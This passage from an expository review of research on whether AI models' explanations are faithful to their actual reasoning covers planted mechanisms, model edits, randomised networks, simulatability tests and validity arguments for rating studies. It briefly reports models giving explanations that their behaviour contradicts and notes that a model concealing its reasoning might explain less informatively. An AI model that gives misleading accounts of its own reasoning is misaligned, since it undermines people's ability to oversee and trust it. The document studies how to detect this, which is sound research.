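The first row shows that the training largely worked, but the set weights account for only about 71% of the variance in GPT-4o's estimated weights. Some of the remaining variance is estimation error, and some probably reflects real departures from the set weights. A rating study should therefore use the estimated weights as its criterion, because using the set weights could mark an explanation wrong for accurately describing what the model did.

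The estimated weights summarise the model's choices, and a model could make the same choices without computing a weighted total. The weights can therefore show whether ceiling height counted for more than floor area, but not whether an account of the internal calculation is right. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models' reports came from introspection. Fine-tuning on the choices may instead have taught the models to give matching reports as a side effect.

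The study had no human raters, but its random weights would suit a rating study well. The model is as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones, so a sensible-sounding report is no more likely to be true than a strange one. The original models' reports confirm this, because they reflected ordinary preferences and were almost useless as guides to the new weights. In the earlier model of ratings, where r is the correlation between faithfulness and plausibility, random weights bring r close to 0. Ratings based only on plausibility would then have no correlation with faithfulness, down from 0.18, while ratings that also gave some weight to faithfulness would still have a correlation of 0.28. Raters would need evidence, such as a sample of the model's choices, to judge faithfulness.

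### Editing a stored fact

Researchers can also change what a model treats as true. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, use such edits in a framework called Causal Diagnosticity. They edit a model to make two versions, one in which Berlin is the capital of France and one in which London is. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

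The same idea applies to longer reasoning. An ordinary model asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits should answer two, and so should a model edited to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture.

Zaman and Srivastava used these pairs to test seven faithfulness metrics. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

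D = (1/n) × Σ 1[score of faithful explanation i > score of unfaithful explanation i],

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give about 0.5. The table shows results for five metrics applied to reasoning texts, on two of the four tasks:

| Metric | Facts: Qwen 2.5 7B | Facts: Gemma 2 9B | Counting: Qwen 2.5 7B | Counting: Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
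| Cut the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Add a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

The metric that replaces the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation in 82% of Qwen's fact-checking pairs but only 28% of Gemma's, so validating it on Qwen alone would have been badly misleading. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric. It beat chance by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight combinations of task and model, though never by much. No metric significantly beat chance on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. Sun cites this work when describing faithfulness measurement as an open validation problem.

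Some of the lowest scores in the study are misleading. A metric that checks whether an explanation mentions a word inserted into the question scored 0.000 throughout. It gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and the formula counts a tie as a failure, so the metric could score zero without favouring the unfaithful explanations. Ties probably also explain much of why graded versions of metrics did better than yes-or-no versions in every comparison.

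The main uncertainty is whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava mostly edited models by stating the new fact in the prompt. They checked the edits by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the model than the other one. It nearly always was for fact-checking, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. Many of the analogy labels may therefore be wrong, which makes CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 on Gemma's analogies, the highest in the study, hard to interpret. The check is also fairly weak, because stating a fact in the prompt makes a sentence that repeats it more predictable, whether or not the model used that fact to answer. Changing the model's weights instead gave similar results for the metrics overall, though their order shifted somewhat.

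No people rated these explanations, but researchers could calculate D for human raters in the same way. Knowing geography would not help, since both explanations about France are false. Raters who saw only the question, the answer and one explanation at a time should score about 0.5, if ties count as half. Raters who also saw the edited model's answers to related questions, such as which city the French president works in, could do better. The researchers would have to hide any prompt that stated the edited fact, or raters could copy the answer from it.

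### Randomising a model's weights

Randomisation instead produces a model that has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such tests for image heatmaps. One replaces the network's weights, the numbers it adjusts during training, with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them. If the heatmaps barely change, they cannot be showing what the network learned.

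Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, failed. Their heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. Heatmaps from other methods changed numerically but still looked convincing. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. People who rated those heatmaps by eye could easily have accepted them.

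Passing the tests does not show that a heatmap is faithful, because the heatmap could change with the weights and still be wrong. Failure is stronger evidence that a method is unfaithful, but whether a method fails depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. With a single object on a plain background, a good heatmap and a useless one may both just outline the object.

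A rating study could use a randomised network as a negative control, because high ratings of its explanations would have to be mistaken. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 participants whether they would recommend several dog-breed classifiers, including one with a randomised top layer. Participants firmly rejected that classifier because its labels were wrong, and rarely because of its heatmaps. A control therefore has to keep the predictions the same, for example by showing the trained network's correct label with a heatmap from each network. Raters who scored the two heatmaps equally would not be responding to anything the trained network had learned.

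This control suits labels for internal features but not written explanations, because a language model with random weights produces gibberish that anyone would reject. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests a common way of finding and labelling such features in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A small extra network, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal states into many features, few of which are active at once. A language model writes a label for each feature, then uses the label to judge which words activate it. The score measures how accurate those judgements are.

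Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights with randomised copies. The scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. A control in which each word received new random numbers every time it appeared scored close to chance, so the procedure can give low scores.

The labels for the random networks may have been accurate. A random network still treats each word consistently, so one of its features may well respond to a single word, and a label that names that word is correct. But the high score is not evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned. Counting the different words that activated each feature was more informative, because features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but not in the random ones.

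Researchers still use these scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 0.866 for a model in which most neurons stay inactive and 0.565 for a small conventional one, and cites earlier evidence that the scores align closely with human assessments. If the scores do align, people would probably also find many features of a random network easy to interpret, though Heap and colleagues did not test this with people. Random guessing, which scores 0.5, is too weak a baseline because accurate labels for a random network also score higher than that.

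### Telling people how faithful an explanation is

Researchers can also invent the model and tell participants how faithful each explanation is, to test whether people use evidence of faithfulness when they have it. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues did this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants saw butterfly pictures or chest X-rays, each with a highlighted region that had supposedly driven a model's prediction. Some highlighted regions were where an expert would look, and others were not. Each explanation also had an "F-score", which participants learned to read as a measure of faithfulness. It was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95).

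The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to distinguish male from female monarch butterflies. The students were therefore the experts on butterflies and the doctors the experts on X-rays. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much an aligned region or a high F-score raised the average rating:

| Group | Aligned region, high F-score | Aligned region, low F-score | High F-score, aligned region | High F-score, unaligned region |
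|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies: laypeople | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Butterflies: experts | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| X-rays: laypeople | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| X-rays: experts | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness and experts on alignment. The evidence about experts is strong. Alignment had a significant effect in every comparison, including a third task in which the researchers had taught both groups. The evidence about laypeople is much weaker, because only one of their four faithfulness effects (0.80) was significant. On X-rays with an aligned region, the F-score actually moved the doctors more than the students (0.82 against 0.32), although neither effect was significant after correction for the number of tests. (The paper gives the corrected threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 tests is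 about 0.0014, which fits the results it marks as significant.)

Experts are right to care about alignment when an explanation is faithful. A doctor should reject a model that actually diagnoses pneumonia from the wrong part of the X-ray. But when the F-score is 0.05, raters can learn almost nothing about the model from the highlighted region, so alignment should hardly affect their ratings. Alignment still raised the doctors' ratings by 1.11 points, about three-fifths of its effect when the F-score was high. Giving raters evidence of faithfulness is therefore not enough, because experts in particular may still judge whether the explanation fits what they know. However, these participants were rating models, and they might use the same evidence better if asked directly whether the explanation was faithful.

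### Whether results carry over to natural mechanisms

The main objection to known-mechanism studies is that planted mechanisms may be simpler than natural ones. A hospital tag is a single visible cause, and an explanation either names it or does not. A large model may combine many weak influences that have no everyday names, so that most explanations are partly true. Sixt and colleagues criticised earlier user studies for relying on one simple bias, such as a background or a watermark. When they planted two less obvious biases, the 50 participants in a first study struggled to find both. Raters who can spot a hospital tag may therefore be unable to judge explanations of a natural mechanism.

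A rating method's failure on a planted mechanism is more informative than its success, because a method that cannot detect a simple, known mechanism is unlikely to detect a complicated one. Suppose half of all rating methods work on natural mechanisms, and 90% of those also work on planted ones, compared with 50% of the rest. Success on a planted mechanism then raises the chance that a method works on natural ones from 50% to 64%, while failure lowers it to 17%.

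This reasoning assumes that the model really used the planted mechanism and that raters had evidence that could have revealed it. Raters who see only identical printouts will fail because of the study's materials, not because of poor judgement.

Planted mechanisms can also be harder to judge than natural ones, because researchers often choose strange ones. Raters who accept any sensible reason will fail on a lending model that rejects people who apply after 11 p.m., but they may often be right about ordinary lenders' models. Their failure shows that they are judging plausibility, but their ratings could still be useful for ordinary models.

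Researchers can test directly whether results from planted mechanisms carry over to natural ones. Plunkett and colleagues also had their models choose on behalf of 100 new characters for whom they had set no weights, so the models relied on their own assumptions about what each character would want. Before any training in reporting, GPT-4o's reports correlated at 0.46 with the weights it used for these characters, not far below the 0.54 for planted weights. Training it to report planted weights accurately raised the figure to 0.71, and GPT-4o mini improved from 0.40 to 0.70. Training on planted mechanisms thus helped with natural ones, although both involved the same kind of choice between two options, and the experiment tested the models' own reports rather than human ratings. No similar experiment has yet compared human raters' accuracy on planted and natural mechanisms.

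## Predicting the model's behaviour instead of rating the explanation

Researchers rarely know the mechanism of a model in everyday use, but they can usually run it again. They can ask an observer to predict from the explanation what the model will do with a different input, then run the model on that input and score the prediction. The observer doesn't have to judge whether the explanation is faithful. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the model's behaviour from an explanation.

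In the loan example, both models refuse the applicant with the explanation "income too low", but model A uses only the income and model B only the postcode. An observer who believes the explanation would make these predictions about altered applications:

| Change to the application | Prediction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Postcode with few defaults | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
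| Both of these changes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Different job title | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

All four predictions are right for model A, but the first two are wrong for model B. The observer saw identical printouts and made identical predictions, so the difference in scores comes entirely from running the models. Running them provides evidence about the mechanism that a rating based on the printout cannot. The test is also less biased against strange explanations. Raters might dismiss "applied after 11 p.m." as absurd, but an observer who assumes it is true will predict that model's behaviour well.

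### From forward simulation to altered inputs

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change to produce a different one. Forward simulation is trivial if the explanation reveals the output, as "income too low" does.

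In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) avoided this problem by testing people on inputs other than the ones explained. They also simplified the counterfactual task by editing the input themselves and asking people to predict the new output. They measured accuracy before and after people saw explanations, and balanced the inputs that the model got right against those it got wrong.

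Balancing matters because people can predict a good model without understanding it. If a model is right 90% of the time, an observer who always predicts the correct answer will match 90% of its outputs. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, the same strategy scores 50%. People tend to expect an AI to decide as they would. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), participants who saw no explanations predicted the AI far better when it was right than when it was wrong.

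Hase and Bansal collected over 2,100 predictions from 32 students about how classifiers of film reviews and personal incomes would behave. Only two of the five explanation methods improved the students' accuracy by a statistically significant amount. LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour around one input with a simple formula, raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data. A method that compares each input with a typical case raised it by 9.5 points on edited inputs. Both results are uncertain because the study made 20 comparisons, and we would expect about one to reach significance by chance.

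The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model behaved as it did, which is close to rating its faithfulness. These ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped with edited inputs. Students gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of four methods that did not clearly improve their predictions.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, extended counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write freely. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer should infer that it will say the same of penguins. Language models generated follow-up questions for each explanation, and annotators decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied. If C is the set of questions for which it implied one, then

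precision = (1/|C|) × Σ 1[implied answer to question i = model's answer to question i].

They also measured generality, which is higher when an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to a more varied set of questions. "All birds can fly" is very general, but it would have low precision for a model that correctly answers that penguins can't fly.

Precision averaged about 80% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In one failure, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but denied that pork belly would be hard to find. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predicted the answers without an explanation, so the 80% does not show how much the explanations helped. But precision does respond to bad explanations, falling from 83% to 38% when they made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen.

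Precision was almost unrelated to human ratings of plausibility, with an average correlation of 0.01 across four explanations for the same question. Chen and colleagues argue that noise cannot explain this, because different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39. But that correlation does not account for noise in precision, which was estimated from only about six questions per explanation. The true relationship could therefore be modest, but it is unlikely to be strong.

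### How much explanations help other language models

The largest recent test is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They wanted an alternative to hint tests, which reveal little about stronger models that no longer follow the hints. Their observers, called predictors, were five language models, and no people took part. The procedure was:

1. One of 18 models answered a question and explained its answer. For example, it judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease.
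2. The researchers selected a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differed in no more than two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. Each predictor saw the original case, the model's answer and the new case. It predicted the model's answer to the new case, first without the explanation and then with it.
4. The model answered the new case, and the researchers scored the predictions.

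They used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, three concerned incomes, staff departures and bank marketing, and one contained moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Using real cases avoided incoherent edits, such as medically inconsistent patients. The main measure was

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

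This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations produced. It is 1 if they make every prediction right, 0 if they do not help, and negative if they make predictions worse.

On the first two altered loan applications alone, an observer who guesses without the explanation predicts half of each model's decisions correctly. Believing "income too low" then raises accuracy to 100% for model A and lowers it to 0% for model B, so the normalised gains are 1 and −1. But an observer who already assumed that income mattered would make the same predictions with or without the explanation, so it would bring no gain for either model, although it is true of model A. The measure therefore depends on what the observer already believes, and a gain of zero does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

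Explanations helped for all 18 models, as these examples show:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The smallest models had the lowest gains, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently have higher gains. The gain varied more between datasets, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse, with a normalised gain of −30% for Gemma 3 12B.

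Some errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible score by running two models repeatedly. A predictor that knew each model's most common answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

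Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models they list. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, clearly contradicting its explanation. The 6% to 15% range may overstate how often explanations mislead, because the definition includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway.

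The results are averages for tasks with two possible answers, and Mayne and colleagues caution that these averages may not be enough where a single failure is serious. The tasks also gave models no clear reason to hide their reasoning, and an explanation from a model that is trying to conceal something might be much less informative.

### How much of the gain is specific to the model

An explanation could help an observer without revealing anything about the particular model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains:

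| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which is good evidence that they contain some information specific to the model. But the substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. The gain they achieved is not necessarily spurious, because two models may decide in similar ways, and an explanation written by one can then be true of both. If another lender's model also relied on income, its explanation would describe model A accurately.

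Part of the gain may come simply from predictors expecting fewer changes. Without an explanation, they often expected an answer to change when it did not. The predictor gpt-oss-20b made this error in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced the figure to 18.2%. Any explanation that makes the original answer sound firm could have this effect, including "income too low" for model B.

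This correction could account for the whole gain. Explanations raised gpt-oss-20b's overall accuracy by 10.9 points. If at least 64% of answers stayed the same, the 17.2-point improvement on those cases would be enough to produce that increase, and the explanations would not have helped this predictor anticipate changes. Reporting accuracy separately for changed and unchanged answers would show whether this was the case.

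The source of the model-specific information is also unclear. In a summary of their study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to observe their own reasoning, or may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training. A model that had learned "I usually refuse people with low incomes" could give a predictive explanation of a decision without examining how it reached that decision.

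In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) also found that one model's explanations can help predict other models' answers. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Llama 3 8B's reasoning texts raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task.

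In one of their examples, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning text already states that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so the predictor could work out that the model would decline to answer. It did not need to know how the model had reached its original answer.

A fixed template that quoted the passage sentence with the most influence on the answer improved exact predictions by 10 to 17 points. When a language model rewrote the same kind of evidence as smoother prose, which raters might well have preferred, the improvement was only about 2 points, perhaps because the rewriting lost some of the quoted detail.

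### Whether people predict better

An earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), tested people as well as language models. Twenty-eight participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, before and after reading GPT-4's explanation. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
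|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the evidence is weak. The results for the separate question types add up to only about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. The rise in confidence is much clearer. If the participants had rated the explanations, they would probably have called them helpful, even though the explanations had barely improved their predictions.

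The participants' written reasons suggest that they predicted well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, and badly when it contained a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One participant noticed that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as an example of a persuasive explanation that did not help to predict the model.

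Language models acting as judges gained far more from the explanations than people did. Average accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. These gains are not directly comparable with the 2 points for people, because the judges could decline to predict and the participants could not. Some of the judges' improvement may have come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the judge made the same prediction as the participants only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

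This is a problem for studies that use only language models as observers. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but on the narrower question of what an explanation logically implied. Mayne and colleagues show that explanations contain information a language model can use, but whether people would use it equally well remains untested.

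### An unfaithful explanation that improves decisions

Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of an explanation that helps its users without being faithful. An imaginary system highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers whose highlights look sensible and doubt the others, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

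Suppose the model classifies 80% of film reviews correctly and a user working alone gets 70% right, including 70% of those the model gets wrong. The user accepts the model's answer when it comes with highlighted words and decides alone when it comes with highlighted punctuation. The user's accuracy is then

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.94,

which is better than either could achieve alone. A study that scored explanations by users' success would rank this system highly. It would really be measuring how well the highlights signal that an answer is correct.

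The same trick can defeat forward simulation if observers see the explanation of the output they have to predict. The explanation highlights words when the model gives the correct label and punctuation when it does not, so an observer who knows the correct label and has learned this pattern can predict the model's output perfectly.

It works much less well on altered inputs. Suppose the model called a review positive because of the word "wonderful", and the system happened to highlight "plot" and "Tuesday". An observer who believes the highlights will expect removing "plot" to change the answer and removing "wonderful" to leave it the same. Both predictions are wrong. The example is therefore a strong objection to scoring users' success at their own task, but only a weak objection to scoring their predictions of how the model responds to relevant changes.

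### Good predictions without the right mechanism

An explanation can correctly predict a model's behaviour and still be wrong about its mechanism. "Income too low" correctly predicts model B's decisions whenever income and postcode change together. If they changed together in 90% of the test cases, the explanation would predict at least 90% of the decisions correctly. Only cases where income and postcode change separately could show that the explanation is wrong.

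Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of prediction as a test of faithfulness to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It is fairly safe to assume that following a full description of the model's reasoning would lead to the model's decisions, so wrong predictions count against an explanation. But it is doubtful that matching predictions show matching reasoning, because different computations can produce the same outputs. A loan model might compare each applicant with thousands of past borrowers and still refuse almost exactly the people whose income is below a certain figure. An explanation that named this figure would predict the model well without describing the comparison.

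Researchers disagree about whether an explanation that helps people predict a model is therefore faithful. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the observer must be human. Mayne and colleagues describe a normalised gain of 1 as perfect faithfulness. Hong and Roth warn that an explanation can improve predictions without faithfully describing the model's internal decision process. Their caution seems right if faithfulness means truth to the internal computation, because a perfect score shows only that the explanation was enough to predict the model on the cases tested. That may be all an applicant needs to know before applying again, but an engineer who wants to find and remove the part of the model that responds to postcodes would need to know more.

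### Choosing the altered inputs

The test's results depend heavily on the new inputs. The explanation scores 50% on model B across the four altered loan applications, but it would score 0% on the first two alone and 100% on the last two alone. In Hong and Roth's study of people, accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how the researchers had changed the question.

Each way of choosing inputs has a weakness. Chen and colleagues generated questions from the explanation, which tests what the explanation states but can miss what it leaves out. If the explanation were "income too low", the questions would probably be about income. If one mentioned the postcode, annotators could decide that the explanation implied no answer, and the question would not count towards precision. Mayne and colleagues chose cases without regard to the explanation, which is how the dilemma with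 the men and women exposed a factor that GPT-5.2 had not mentioned. But real cases may rarely separate factors that usually occur together.

If a new input differs too much from the original, predicting the model's answer can depend on things the explanation doesn't cover. Mayne and colleagues criticise an example from earlier work in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer who understands the explanation perfectly can still predict the wrong answer, because it depends on what the model has learned about dollar bills. In Mayne and colleagues' own data, the gain from explanations shrank as they allowed the new case to differ in more features.

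A test meant to distinguish model A from model B should therefore include realistic applications in which only the income or only the postcode changes. These are the cases where the two possible reasons for the refusal lead to different predictions.

### Helping readers find mistakes

An explanation can also be useful by helping people check whether an answer is right. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) studied this with 50 participants and six formats for presenting GPT-5's reasoning. The formats included ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by a solution, and a series of smaller problems. They inserted one mistake into some of the texts and asked participants to find it.

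| Format | Share who preferred it | Mistakes located | False alarms on correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Participants preferred the plan format by a margin of only two people, but found far fewer mistakes in it. The false-alarm rates are imprecise, since 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to two and five false alarms among 26 texts. The gap in locating mistakes is much larger, though it rests on only six problems. This gap is another reason not to treat people's liking for an explanation as evidence of how well it works.

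Lim and colleagues state that they do not treat the texts as faithful records of the model's computation. Finding mistakes in these texts is also a different task from judging faithfulness, because the researchers added the mistakes after GPT-5 had written its answers, so the mistakes could not have influenced those answers. A participant who found a mistake had correctly judged the written argument but had learned nothing about how GPT-5 reached its conclusion.

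An explanation can likewise be faithful but hard to check, or unfaithful but easy to check. Suppose model B refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but gives a clear calculation showing that the applicant cannot afford the repayments. A bank employee could use the calculation to confirm that the refusal was reasonable. But the calculation would not be the reason the model refused, and it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the model's decision on a richer applicant with the same postcode.

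## Designing a rating study that tracks the mechanism

Readers can tell what an explanation claims, and interventions can show whether the claim is true. A study that combines readers' judgments with interventions can produce scores that depend on the mechanism, but it still needs an argument connecting those scores to its conclusion. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) describes how to construct such an argument.

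### From a score to a decision

Kane, like Messick, holds that researchers validate interpretations and uses of scores, not tests. They first write down every inference between the score and the conclusion, with the assumption behind each. They then look for evidence for and against those assumptions. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the method, lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation to real-world performance, and implications for a decision. For ratings of explanations, the third inference leads from the score to faithfulness itself:

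| Step | Assumption | Evidence required | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | Raters record what the explanation says, and each test changes only what it should | Trained raters, hidden items with known answers, checks on the altered inputs | Raters miss claims that are plainly in the text |
| Generalisation | Other raters, cases and runs of the model would give a similar score | A random sample of cases, agreement between independent raters, repeated runs | The score changes markedly on a fresh sample |
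| Construct | Differences in faithfulness cause the differences in scores | Explanations of known mechanisms, some plausible and some not | Plausible unfaithful explanations score as high as faithful ones |
| Decision | Acting on the score leads to good enough outcomes | The costs of each kind of error, and new tests after developers start optimising | The score clears a model like B, which hides its use of postcodes |

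Agreement between raters helps with only one of these steps. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer, lists it as evidence for generalisation.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies Kane's method to machine-learning benchmarks and repeats his comparison of the inferences to the spans of a bridge, since one failed inference can undermine the conclusion. If a researcher gives the construct step a 30% chance of holding and each of the other three steps 95%, the whole argument has a 26% chance of holding, assuming the chances are independent. Using more raters to raise the generalisation step to 99% increases the total to only 27%, whereas raising the construct step to 90% increases it to 77%. The practical guide likewise recommends concentrating on the most questionable assumptions.

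When a step fails, the researcher can sometimes still use the study by narrowing its conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, a well-known test of image classifiers. When other researchers rebuilt the test with new pictures, the classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore stronger evidence of which classifier is better than of how accurate each one is. Similarly, a rating study might show that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's without establishing what share of either model's explanations is faithful.

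Kane's method is compatible with the causal requirement of Borsboom and colleagues, which is listed in the table as the assumption behind the construct step. Freiesleben and Zezulka see the two accounts as complementary because Borsboom and colleagues define what validity is, while Kane describes how researchers can establish it.

### Turning sentences into tests

In this protocol, raters record the claims in each explanation without judging whether they are true. The researchers then test each claim by changing the input and rerunning the model.

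Suppose a lender's model gives this explanation for a refusal: "Your income is too low, and your short time in your job also counted against you. Your postcode played no part." Coders split this into separate claims and turn each one into a prediction. *RewardExplainer* (2026) sets a useful standard for such claims. It explains why a reward model, which scores other models' responses, prefers one response to another. Each statement in its explanations must be atomic (about a single behaviour), generalisable (true beyond the example at hand) and intervenable (testable by changing that behaviour).

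The table shows the results for models A and B, assuming that the researchers can see each model's refusal score as well as its decision:

| Claim | Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher income would have led to approval | Raise the income above model A's threshold | Approves, so the claim is right | Refuses, so the claim is wrong |
| The short time in the job counted against the applicant | Change one year in the job to ten | Same score, so the claim is wrong | Same score, so the claim is wrong |
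| The postcode played no part | Use a postcode with few defaults | Same score, so the claim is right | Approves, so the claim is wrong |

The same explanation has two correct claims out of three for model A and none for model B. If the researchers could see only the decisions, they would have to test the claim about the job on applicants close to the threshold, where a small contribution could change the outcome.

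Coders also need a rule for ambiguous wording. "Your income is too low" could mean that a higher income alone would have led to approval, or just that income was one of several problems. The researchers could ask a sample of applicants how they understand the sentence and test the most common reading. If applicants are evenly split, the researchers should test both readings and report both results.

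Shanklin and colleagues describe three choices behind any faithfulness measure, and researchers should make all of them before they see any results:

- The comparison is the altered case they will use, such as the same application with a higher income.
- The assessment is how they will score the comparison, for example by whether the decision changes or by how far the refusal score falls.
- The aggregation is how they will combine the results. Averaging the three claims gives model A a score of 0.67 and model B a score of 0, but taking the worst claim gives both models 0.

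*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that researchers do not have to identify the hidden influences on a model if their edit is the only controlled difference between two prompts. They can then attribute a change in behaviour to the edit. However, the hidden influences it lists include random variation in the model's output, which can change an answer by itself. If a model refuses an application 90% of the time with or without the edit, one run of each version will give different decisions 18% of the time. Researchers should therefore run both versions many times and compare the refusal rates.

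An explanation can also get a high share of its claims right by saying very little. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations of models that choose actions. A language model finds claims in the explanation and writes five hypotheses, each with a claim, an edit to the situation and the action that the explained model should then take. The paper warns that an explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a broader policy. Researchers can correct for this by adding a fixed set of tests for every explanation. For a loan model, they might always vary income, postcode, debts and job history, then count how many of the factors that affected the result were mentioned in the explanation. If the model adds up points for income and postcode, the explanation "Income too low" could get a perfect score for accuracy while mentioning only one of the two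 factors.

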